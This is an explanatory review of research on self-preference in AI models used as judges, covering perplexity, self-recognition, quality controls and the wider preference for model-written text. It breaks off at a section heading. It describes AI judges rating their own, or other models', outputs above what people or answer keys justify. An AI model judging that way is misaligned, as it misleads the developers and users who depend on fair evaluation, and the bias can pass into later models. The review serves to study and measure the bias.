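# Why language models favour their own outputs, and whether people's egocentric biases work the same way

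## What does it mean for a language model to favour its own output?

Developers now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade writing as well as to produce it. An LLM used this way is called an LLM judge, and it either scores one text or compares two. Because human graders are slow and expensive, developers use LLM judges to rank competing chatbots and choose examples for training new ones. Often the same model that is judging wrote one of the texts. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's outputs higher than an independent standard of quality, such as human votes or an answer key, would justify.

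*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) gives an example of a model favouring its own output. A user typed "Please list the blue items". GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, replied that as a language model it could not see the objects around the user, then listed ten common blue things, such as jeans and a pen, and asked for more context. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model, wrote "Sure" and listed ten items, five of which were also on GPT-4's list. The human vote was for GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer. When GPT-4 judged the two answers without being told which model had written each, it chose its own.

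The vote came from Chatbot Arena, where a user puts one question to two anonymous models, votes for the better answer, and only then learns the models' names (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). So the standard in the blue-items case is one person's taste, applied to two answers that Wataoka and colleagues considered good. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged the pair and chose the plain list, so each model picked its own answer. Only GPT-4's choice looks like bias, because the user happened to prefer the other answer.

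It takes many such pairs to tell a habit from a coincidence, and even then a simple count can mislead. Raw self-preference is how often a judge picks its own output, before any correction for quality. A strong model can have a high raw rate without being biased, since its answers may really be better. A model can also have a low raw rate and still be biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that a Qwen model's answers ranked first in fewer than one percent of judgments, yet Qwen as judge still placed them higher than the rest of the panel did. People who rely on judges worry about unearned self-preference, where a judge favours its own output even though the other output is better.

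### How a model writes, and how it judges

The lists and the verdict came from the same operation. A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all" in this example, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A chatbot writes a paragraph by repeating these steps a few hundred times.

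The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across billions of tokens of web text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights when a prediction is off. The result is a text predictor with no particular tendency to be helpful, which post-training turns into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into instruction tuning on requests with suitable responses, preference alignment on pairs of responses where a person or another language model has chosen one over the other, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. When a language model makes the choices in preference alignment, its leanings as a judge could end up in the next generation of chatbots.

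Post-training also gives an assistant its house style, and Wataoka and colleagues suspect that this style decided cases like the blue items. In individual examples of GPT-4's self-preference, they often found no clear factual error in either answer, only a difference in manner, such as whether the answer stated its premises first. They guess that a model with well-learned policies about how to answer may break ties by choosing the answer that follows those policies more closely.

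A language model needs only a prompt to act as a judge. For pairwise comparisons, Zheng and colleagues wrote a prompt, reused by Wataoka and colleagues, that instructs the model to judge impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let the answers' order or length or the assistants' names affect its decision. The model writes a short explanation, then answers A, B, or C for a tie. For single texts, Zheng and colleagues have the model give a rating from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison detects smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. Scoring single texts requires fewer judgements, but the scores are more likely to shift when the judge model changes. Either format can include a reference answer, which helps with mathematics.

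Such judges became popular because they agree with people fairly well. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human experts on 85 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts matched one another on 81 per cent. The warnings in the prompt don't fully work, though. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65 per cent of cases, and the other judges they tried did worse. Researchers therefore usually run each comparison in both orders.

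A bare letter also doesn't show how probable each choice was, so many studies use the probabilities instead. Wataoka and colleagues divide the probability of "A" by the sum of the probabilities of "A" and "B". If the model puts 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B, answer A scores 0.75. They then swap the order of the answers and average the answer's two scores. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) scores single texts from one to five, weighting each possible grade by its probability. If the model puts half its probability on 4 and half on 5, the text scores 4.5. In these studies, a model "favours" an answer when it puts more probability on that answer's letter, or on the higher grades.

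Panickssery and colleagues count a text as the judge's own when the same underlying model generated it, under a different prompt. The run that judges the text has no record of the run that wrote it. It receives the text in a fresh prompt, which usually doesn't identify the author.

### Perplexity

Perplexity puts a number on how surprising a text is to a particular model. One runs the model over the text, notes the probability p_i that it gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

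perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

where N is the number of tokens. Take a text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −0.693, −1.386 and −1.386, which average −1.040, and exp(1.040) is about 2.8. If all four tokens had a probability of 0.1, each logarithm would be −2.303 and the perplexity would be 10. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, gives the equivalent form, the Nth root of one over the probability of the whole text, which is easier to check by hand: the first four probabilities multiply to 1/64, and the fourth root of 64 is again about 2.8. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. The lowest possible value is 1, for a text in which the model gave every token a probability of 1.

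A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it consists of tokens to which the model assigned high probability. Suppose the model in the textbook example repeatedly completes "So long and thanks for" with one word, drawn from its four options with probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Its perplexity on the words it produces is about 3.4. Suppose a second model has the same four options with the probabilities reversed, so that it writes "that" 44 per cent of the time and "all" only 8 per cent. The first model's perplexity on the second model's words is about 7.2.

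A model's perplexity is usually, but not always, lower on its own text. A third model that wrote "all" every time would produce text on which the first model's perplexity is 1/0.44, or about 2.3, which is lower than on its own. Sufficiently bland text can therefore be more predictable to a model than the text it writes itself. In practice, Wataoka and colleagues found that every model whose probabilities they could obtain had lower average perplexity on its own text. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not among them, so the perplexity of the two blue lists is unknown.

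### Two explanations

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models prefer their own outputs because they recognise them. On this account, something in the wording or layout lets the judge tell its own outputs from other texts, an ability known as self-recognition, and this leads it to score its own higher. GPT-4 would have chosen the hedged list because it recognised the list as its own.

In the familiarity account from Wataoka and colleagues, a judge can favour its own text without recognising it as its own. Judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. A judge's own text tends to have low perplexity, so it benefits more often than other text does, and self-preference is a by-product. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) calls own-output preference "a special case of familiarity".

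The blue-items case cannot show whether a judge favours text because it is familiar or because the judge recognises it as its own. Even if a person typed out GPT-4's list word for word, the judge would receive the same prompt and return the same distribution of verdicts, whichever account is true. The two accounts make different predictions about texts that are highly predictable to the judge but recognisably somebody else's. Such a text should get a bonus if familiarity explains the preference, but not if recognition does.

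Self-recognition and a preference for predictable text can also overlap, because a model might recognise its own writing by its low perplexity. Panickssery and colleagues make a similar point about verbosity. If a model identifies its own text by its wordiness, they argue, then wordiness is part of how recognition works and not a competing explanation. The distinction still affects how one would reduce the bias. Panickssery and colleagues suggest disguising who wrote a text before the judge receives it. Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving less weight to any judge for which the text has low perplexity, which makes sense only if predictability causes the bias.

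### What researchers have called it

Zheng and colleagues took the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology, citing a 1986 paper on how people evaluate themselves and others. They did not establish that models have this bias. GPT-4's win rate was 10 per cent higher when it was the judge than when humans were, and Claude-v1's was 25 per cent higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to settle the question. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, still uses the term.

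Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, preferred the term "egocentric bias", after a 1979 paper by the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly. They applied it to a judge that picks its own response over others, while conceding that a strong model may do so because its responses are better. Later papers use the term for other measurements. In *FinGrAct* (2025), it means that a judge scores its own model's explanations above the human ratings. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), it means that a judge changes its choice when the word "(You)" appears beside one of the answers. This tests the effect of an authorship label, a statement in the prompt about who wrote the text. A model could be swayed by the label without favouring its own unlabelled text, or the reverse. Figures for "egocentric bias" from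 different papers may therefore not be comparable.

"Narcissism" is the most loaded name for this tendency, and the least apt for the paper that popularised it. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, studied automatic metrics that score summaries without asking the model for a judgement. The score is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the summary's tokens. With equal weights of 1/N, where N is the number of tokens, that sum is exactly the negative logarithm of perplexity, so a text that is probable under the model scores well by construction. This arithmetic is enough to explain the inflated scores, without the ego in the paper's title. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, apply the label "LLM Narcissism" to LLM judges in general and also explain it statistically, as treating the likelihood of each token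 as if it were quality.

Some authors use psychological terms more literally. *neuralFOMO* (2025) defines narcissism as persistent positive self-evaluation, following research on people, and finds it in most of the models that rated themselves against peers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) calls its measure a "philautia score", from the Greek for self-love. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) questions the label, since a judge may choose its own answer simply because it cannot identify the right one.

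All these names come from the study of people, or from words for human character, and they imply a likeness between models and people that nobody has yet shown. In people, self-enhancement suggests a wish to think well of oneself, but a model's higher probability on the letter A is not evidence of such a wish. "Self-preference" is more neutral, though it still contains the word "self", so Panickssery and colleagues specify that they use it empirically, "without claiming that the LLMs have any notion or representation of itself". They treat self-preference and self-recognition as separate measurements, so a model can prefer text it generated without recognising that it did so.

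## How large is the preference once quality is taken into account?

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and then each model ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4 per cent of comparisons. This may partly reflect the quality of its answers, because Opus came first in 69.3 per cent of rankings across the whole panel, far more often than any other model. Raw scores can also suggest that a model disfavours its own text. For ten 2026 judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the gap between scores for the judge's own text and scores for other text ranged from +1.09 (Kimi K2.6) to −0.90 (one of the Qwen3.6 models), before any control for quality.

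Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the problem as an equation:

P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is how much better the judge's own answer really is, b is the judge's bias towards it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If δ is 1 and b is 0, the judge picks its own answer 73 per cent of the time, and the excess over 50 per cent is due entirely to quality. If δ is 0 and b is 1, the rate is the same, but the excess is due entirely to bias. If δ is −1 and b is 1, the judge picks its own answer 50 per cent of the time and looks impartial. Counting wins can't separate δ from b, so studies need an outside estimate of δ, and they differ mostly in where they get it.

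### Human votes

Wataoka and colleagues used Chatbot Arena users' votes to measure a judge model's bias towards its own answers. They adapted equal opportunity, a fairness test that requires a classifier to identify the deserving cases equally well in two groups. Their bias score is the judge's rate of agreement with the voters on pairs where the voters chose the judge's own answer, minus its rate of agreement on pairs where they chose the other answer. A score of 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

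Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 (94.5 per cent). They preferred the other model's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 (42.4 per cent). The difference of 52 percentage points is the largest among the eight judges in the study.

That figure exaggerates how far GPT-4 leaned towards itself, because the two groups are so unequal in size. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 of 2,238 pairs and the voters chose it in 1,960, a difference of 52 pairs, or 2.3 percentage points. GPT-4 disagreed with the voters on 268 pairs, 160 of them in its own favour and 108 against. If those disagreements had split evenly, 134 each way, GPT-4 would have had no overall lean, but its agreement rates would have been 93.2 and 51.8 per cent and its bias score would still have been 0.41. The actual split is too uneven to attribute to chance, so the data support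 some self-preference in GPT-4. But most of the 0.52 arises because GPT-4 usually had the better answer.

The same score can make weak judges look unbiased. A judge that guesses at random agrees with the voters half the time in both groups and scores 0. Two open models, Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, had clearly positive scores. The rest scored near zero, and three (oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b) were slightly negative. Those three were small models even for 2023, so their low scores could mean either fairness or guessing. All eight models are now outdated as judges, and their scores are mainly of historical interest.

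### Answer keys and panels of judges

Answers to mathematics and programming problems can be marked right or wrong without people voting on them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU), and programming tasks checked by running the code (MBPP+). Eleven open-weight judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. To tell whether a judge's preference for its own answer was justified, the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

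Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly justified. The correlation between a model's accuracy and how often it chose itself was between 0.77 and 0.82 on each of the three tasks. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, chose its own answer on MATH500, that answer was the correct one about 97 per cent of the time. But when it was wrong and its opponent was right, it chose its own answer in 86 per cent of cases on MATH500 and 73 per cent on MMLU.

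These figures are compatible because they are percentages of different things. Suppose a judge chooses correctly in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and chooses itself in 910 of those. In the 40 pairs it gets wrong, it chooses itself 34 times. Of its 944 votes for itself, 910, or 96 per cent, are correct, yet 85 per cent of its wrong votes are also for itself. Someone ranking many models may be able to tolerate 34 bad votes in 1,000, but the 85 per cent matters more to someone who wants a model to catch its own errors.

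Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but on MATH500 and MMLU they also stuck to their mistakes more often. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. But it could happen without any preference for the model's own text, because a judge that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will mark 54 as correct whoever wrote it.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues used the pooled verdicts of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as "gold judgments". Their bias score is the rate at which a judge prefers its own answers minus the rate at which the panel prefers those same answers. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3 per cent of pairs. The panel chose them in 54.5 per cent, so Qwen2.5-72B, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers.

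Small judges had much higher bias scores. Against the same Llama opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 25.6 points before post-training to 0.2 after it. Here too, guessing is a plausible cause. A judge that cannot tell two answers apart will choose its own about half the time. If the panel chooses that answer 8 per cent of the time, the judge will score about 42 points of bias without favouring its own answers.

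The panel is also only a rough guide. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the panel preferred Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.1-8B 66 per cent of the time, and the people did so 63 per cent of the time. But the panel and the people agreed on only 74 of the pairs. The panel's average was about right because its errors in one direction mostly cancelled its errors in the other.

### A control for judges that cannot tell

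Roytburg and colleagues set out to separate a judge that favours itself from a judge that simply judges badly. They begin by splitting the bias into two parts:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is actually better. LSP is the average probability that the judge puts on its own answer in those pairs, and ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the same average for pairs in which its own answer is worse. The product (1 − Acc) × ILSP is called "unearned credit", and Acc × (1 − LSP) is called "unrecognized merit".

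GPT-4's counts from Chatbot Arena illustrate the split if we treat each vote as the truth and each verdict as a probability of 0 or 1. Acc is 0.876, ILSP is 160/278 = 0.576 and LSP is 0.945. Unearned credit is then 0.124 × 0.576, or 7.1 points, and unrecognised merit is 0.876 × 0.055, or 4.8 points. The excess is the difference between them, 2.3 points. A judge can therefore have an overall bias near zero and still give itself substantial unearned credit, if it also overlooks enough of its own good work.

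Unearned credit alone doesn't show a preference for oneself, since a coin-tossing judge has an ILSP of 50 per cent. So Roytburg and colleagues looked for another model that had also given a worse answer to the same question, and had the judge compare that answer with the same better answer, which they call the reference. Writing s(x) for the probability that the judge picks x over the reference, the quantity of interest is

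s(own worse answer) − s(another model's worse answer)

If a judge gives 0.60 to its own wrong answer and 0.55 to another model's wrong answer to the same question, only the 0.05 difference is specific to its own text. When several models had answered the same question wrongly, the researchers averaged over them.

They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including both of the Chen papers and the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues. The test covered 16 models from about 2023 to 2024, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs. On average, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured bias, and the remaining 10.4 per cent exceeded the control. Both figures are shares of the bias, not of the verdicts. In 44 per cent of the experiments the judge showed no bias or a negative one, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

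The control also reversed the order of the judges. These are the figures for six sizes of Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval:

| Judge | Probability on its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
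| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model, which had looked so biased when Chen, Wang and colleagues tested it, was in effect choosing at random, whether the worse answer was its own or another model's. The 32B model chose the worse answer much less often. When that answer was its own, though, more than half of the probability it gave that answer was in excess of what it gave other models' worse answers. Anyone choosing a judge by the uncontrolled numbers would have correctly concluded that the 32B model makes fewer errors in its own favour, but would have misjudged which model treats its own text as special.

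Some large effects remained after controlling for quality, but others changed sign. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own wrong answers was 62.0 per cent, 19.3 points above the control, which implies a preference of about 43 per cent for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. GPT-4's preference for its own weaker summaries of CNN news stories was 49.2 per cent, 17.8 points below the control, so its preference for other models' weaker summaries must have been about 67 per cent. This is awkward for the recognition account, since Panickssery and colleagues had used the same kind of summaries to argue for it.

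The spread is so wide that the average of 89.6 per cent is a poor guide to any particular judge. On MATH500, the mean reduction was almost 99 per cent, but that mean includes models whose preference fell below zero, and Qwen2.5-72B still had a preference of 20 points, down from 54.

One weakness of the method is that two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad, so a judge might prefer its own because it is the better of the two. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this. The judges' overall win rates tracked those of the models standing in for them (a correlation of 0.85), and the findings held when they kept only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, or only those of similar ability, though the estimates became noisier. A harder problem is that strong models make few mistakes to study. The MATH500 figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on 20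 wrong answers, the MMLU figure on 50, and GPT-4's CNN figure on 59 summaries. On open-ended tasks, other language models also decided which answer was worse, including GPT-5 for the summaries.

A judge that puts 62 per cent on its own wrong answers is a poor judge of those questions, whatever the reason. Why it does so matters more for rankings, because a judge that is equally lenient towards every model's mistakes does not move its own model up relative to others that make the same mistakes. Extra leniency towards its own answers does favour its model, but the effect on its overall win rate is smaller. If its answer is the worse one in a tenth of pairs, an excess of 19.3 points on those pairs adds about 2 points overall.

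A popular remedy is to have judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges who did this backed their own wrong answers less often, and that models trained for long reasoning improved the most. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and the Qwen judges seemed to favour themselves more after reasoning.

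### Estimates from 2026

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts on a ten-point scale, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, once in each order. The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is how often the judge, comparing two other models' answers, twice picked the one the researchers had designated in advance.

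LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1 per cent of pairs against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3 per cent against a baseline of 42.2 per cent, a bias of −0.229. Eight judges had a positive bias, nine had a negative one, and three were close to zero.

Yang and colleagues tested whether each of the 20 models was a competent judge by giving it 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Seven failed, picking the better answer less than 80 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 55 and 51 per cent, close to guessing, so their negative bias scores mean little. Among the 13 judges that passed, six had a bias above 0.08, four had one below −0.08, and three fell in between. The paper calls the six "Machiavellian Judges", but nothing in the data shows that they were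 acting strategically. Asking these models to reason before judging did not reliably reduce the bias, and sometimes raised it slightly. Making the judge choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by an average of 31.5 per cent in the four models tested.

One weakness of the baseline is that it does not correct for how much other judges like the judge's own answers. It records only how firmly the judge chooses between other models' answers, which is a sensible correction for judges that waver. If most judges like LongCat's writing more than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do, LongCat's score will rise even if it has no special preference for its own text. The label "equal quality" is also approximate. The two scoring models' ratings had a correlation of 0.66, and on deliberately close cases their sorting of pairs matched that of three human experts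 79.8 per cent of the time.

The medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, took the opposite approach, holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. It measured bias as the average place the seven other judges gave an answer, minus the place given by the model that wrote it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranked its own answer above a competitor's 89.5 per cent of the time, which works out at an average place of about 1.7 out of eight. The other judges put the same answers at about 4.7, so its bias is +2.94 places. All eight judges had a positive bias. The smallest was +0.32, for Qwen 3.8 27B, and the average was +1.22 out of a possible seven.

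The bias of the Qwen judges shows up on this measure even though their answers seldom win. Qwen 3.5 122B placed its own answers at about 5.9 on average, while the other judges placed them at about 6.6. Claude Opus 5, whose answers often win, placed its own at 1.04 on average, while the other judges placed them at about 2.0. Since no answer can place above first, its bias of +0.97 is almost as large as the measure allows for answers the others rank that highly. Its bias may therefore be no weaker than that of models with higher bias scores.

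Each judge gave every answer marks out of five. GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 lower than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, evidently because it gives low marks to every model. Any study that compares raw marks between judges therefore risks mistaking a judge's general strictness for a low rating of its own answers.

About an eighth of the 1.22 places is an artefact of ranking. A judge that moves its own answer up must move other answers down, which makes every model's ranking by the other judges slightly worse than it would be with neutral judges. The rest is harder to explain as an artefact, because the bias was +1.26 when the judges received no marking criteria and didn't depend on the order of presentation. It was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62, when the same eight models ranked simulated consultations with patients. Each judge rated its own answers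 more highly than other models did, but only the physicians' blinded review, which is not yet complete, could show whose rankings are more accurate.

*M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, applies the same idea to judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, comparing each judge's score for a response with the other two judges' scores. It found very little self-preference, mostly in the Google judge. Having a judge score its own model's output changed the three judges' average score by only about 0.01.

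*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) again uses human judgements as the standard. It is a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. For each pair, a person said which answer was better on five criteria, or called a tie. The researchers tested whether model judges favoured their own answers, or those of other models from the same developer, more than the annotators and a set of control judges did. Nine of the 12 combinations of judge and writer showed an excess preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points, while Llama-3.3-70B disfavoured its own by 3.2 points. The largest figure, 11.0, was for GPT-5 judging answers by GPT-4, a different model from the same company.

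The bias in *PRIMEAPE* also varied by criterion, averaging 5.7 points for overall quality, 5.3 for naturalness and only 1.7 for safety. Annotators called 94.6 per cent of the safety comparisons a tie, so the responses may have differed too little in safety for judges to favour one. Mikhailov and colleagues point to a similar pattern in Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which found more bias on subjective criteria than on verifiable ones. Their human labels are a weak standard, since a single annotator labelled each pair before a reviewer checked the work.

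A 2026 experiment by Guey and Bougault, reviewed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found no self-preference when it tested whether models resist valid corrections to their own writing. A model wrote a draft, and a program confirmed that the draft broke one of the user's instructions and that a proposed edit would fix it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit, either in the conversation where it had written the draft or as a fresh copy with no sign of who wrote it. Across four mid-tier model families and 85 comparisons, models rejected good edits 5.1 points less often as authors than as fresh copies, with a 95 per cent interval from 12.9 points less to 2.7 points more. The sample was too small to rule out effects below about 13 points, and every figure in *PRIMEAPE* is smaller than that. The fresh copy was also the same model reading its own text, so the experiment could not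 detect a bias that both versions share.

### Why the estimates disagree

Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model from late 2024, gets contradictory results in several of these studies. Using their control, Roytburg and colleagues found that it favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points on MMLU and 9.0 on code, but by −3.8 on MATH500. Yang and colleagues measured a bias of −0.151, among the most negative in their study, and *PRIMEAPE* also found a slightly negative bias. The weights are the same or nearly the same in every case, which leaves the task and the method to explain the difference.

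The preference clearly varies by task, though not by a simple rule. Controlling for quality generally removed more of the apparent bias where answers can be checked, with a reduction of about 89 per cent for mathematics and code and about 68 per cent for questions that test truthfulness. But some of the largest remaining effects were on MMLU, which has an answer key. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that post-training may have given models a preference for certain persuasive styles, which then appear in their explanations of multiple-choice answers, but they did not test this. In the medical study, the same eight judges showed about half as much bias on consultations as on written answers. The study measured bias by how many places a judge moved its own work up a list, which may not be comparable between the two tasks, but the difference fits the other evidence that one judge's bias can vary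 by task.

Early studies got the effect of judge strength partly backwards. Weak judges had high scores because they guessed, and guessing against a stronger opponent looks like self-preference. Once guessing is controlled for, larger models tend to show more excess self-preference, at least within the Qwen2.5 family. Among competent judges, ability predicts very little about the size of the bias. Yang and colleagues tested two versions of DeepSeek-V3 that were equally good at identifying the better answer, at 82 per cent each. The March 2025 version had a bias of +0.024, while the later V3.2 had +0.226. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, and its answers ranked fourth of eight.

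The choice of comparator can change the sign of the result even when the judge's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a judge picks its own answer in 20 per cent of equal-quality pairs, and its baseline for other models' answers is 40 per cent. By the method of Yang and colleagues, it has a bias of −0.20 against its own work. But if other judges pick those same answers only 10 per cent of the time, then by the method of the medical study, the judge favours its own work more than the other judges do. A difference like this may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative score among the 20 judges, while Claude Sonnet 5 had a positive one (+0.65 places) in the medical study, though these are different models answering different questions.

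A study that uses a panel of other language models as its standard also cannot detect a preference that all the models share. *M-GATE* acknowledges this limit for its three judges, which might all prefer the phrasing typical of language models. The same limit applies to the gold judgments of Chen, Wang and colleagues, the equal-quality scores of Yang and colleagues, and the outside rankings in the medical study. *PRIMEAPE* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because its five best judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, and on 8.9 per cent of comparisons all five gave a verdict that the human annotator had rejected.

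## Do models prefer their own text, their family's text, or any text written by a model?

GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers in *PRIMEAPE* is not strictly self-preference, because the two are different models. GPT-5 might favour text from any OpenAI model, or it might like the way language models write more than people do. A judge with either habit would also favour its own answers, so a study that tested only those would record the habit as self-preference.

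To separate these possibilities, researchers have several models write texts and have the same models judge all of them. The results form a grid with a row for each writer and a column for each judge, and the cells where a judge meets its own model's text lie on the diagonal. In this made-up grid for three models, each cell gives the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the model's text over one by a person:

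| Text by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Model B | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Model C | 55% | 50% | 45% |

Model A picks its own text 75 per cent of the time, the highest figure in the grid, but it has no particular preference for its own text. Every judge picks A's text most often, and judge A picks each model's text 5 points more often than judge B does. Together, these two effects account for the whole 75 per cent. The diagonal cells, where models judge their own text, average 60 per cent, as do the other six cells.

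In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Dmitrij Żatuchin puts the idea as an equation:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j]

Here y_ij is the share of comparisons in which judge j picks writer i's text, μ is the overall average, a_i is writer i's general appeal, and b_j is judge j's general leaning towards model-written text. The bracket equals 1 when writer and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium. In a complete grid, the best estimate of γ is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the others, because each writer and each judge appears once on the diagonal and equally often off it. In the example, γ is 0. If every judge had picked its own text 5 percentage points more often, γ would be 0.05. The coefficient on a second bracket, equal to 1 when writer and judge are different models from the same family, is the family premium.

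### Text written by any model

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, built such a grid from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. They collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia, and had each model write its own version of each. For products, the models worked from features GPT-4 had extracted from the original description. For papers, they had the full text without the abstract, and for films, only the title and year. A judge then saw the human version beside one model's version, in both orders, and recommended a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. The prompt did not identify the writers.

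Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of text, made the same choices for the versions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives how often the assistants and the models chose the item with the model-written text:

| Text | Research assistants | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Abstracts, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
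| Abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The human assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so some of the models' preference for those may reflect better writing. The difference in taste between models and people is clearest for products, where the assistants mostly preferred the original description. The human baseline is limited, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. But Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reply to Yu et al* that online sellers often hire professionals to write their descriptions, so poor human writing is not an obvious explanation for the product result.

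A judge's lean towards the first text can hide a preference for model-written text, even when researchers swap the order. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first text 80 per cent of the time, whoever wrote it, and the model-written text in 90 per cent of the remaining cases. Its measured preference for model-written text would be only 58 per cent.

All five judges, four of which were not GPT-4, chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 per cent of the time. This preference favours text by any model, not just the judge's own, so "self-preference" is the wrong name for it. Predictability is one possible explanation for why models share it.

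### The own-model premium

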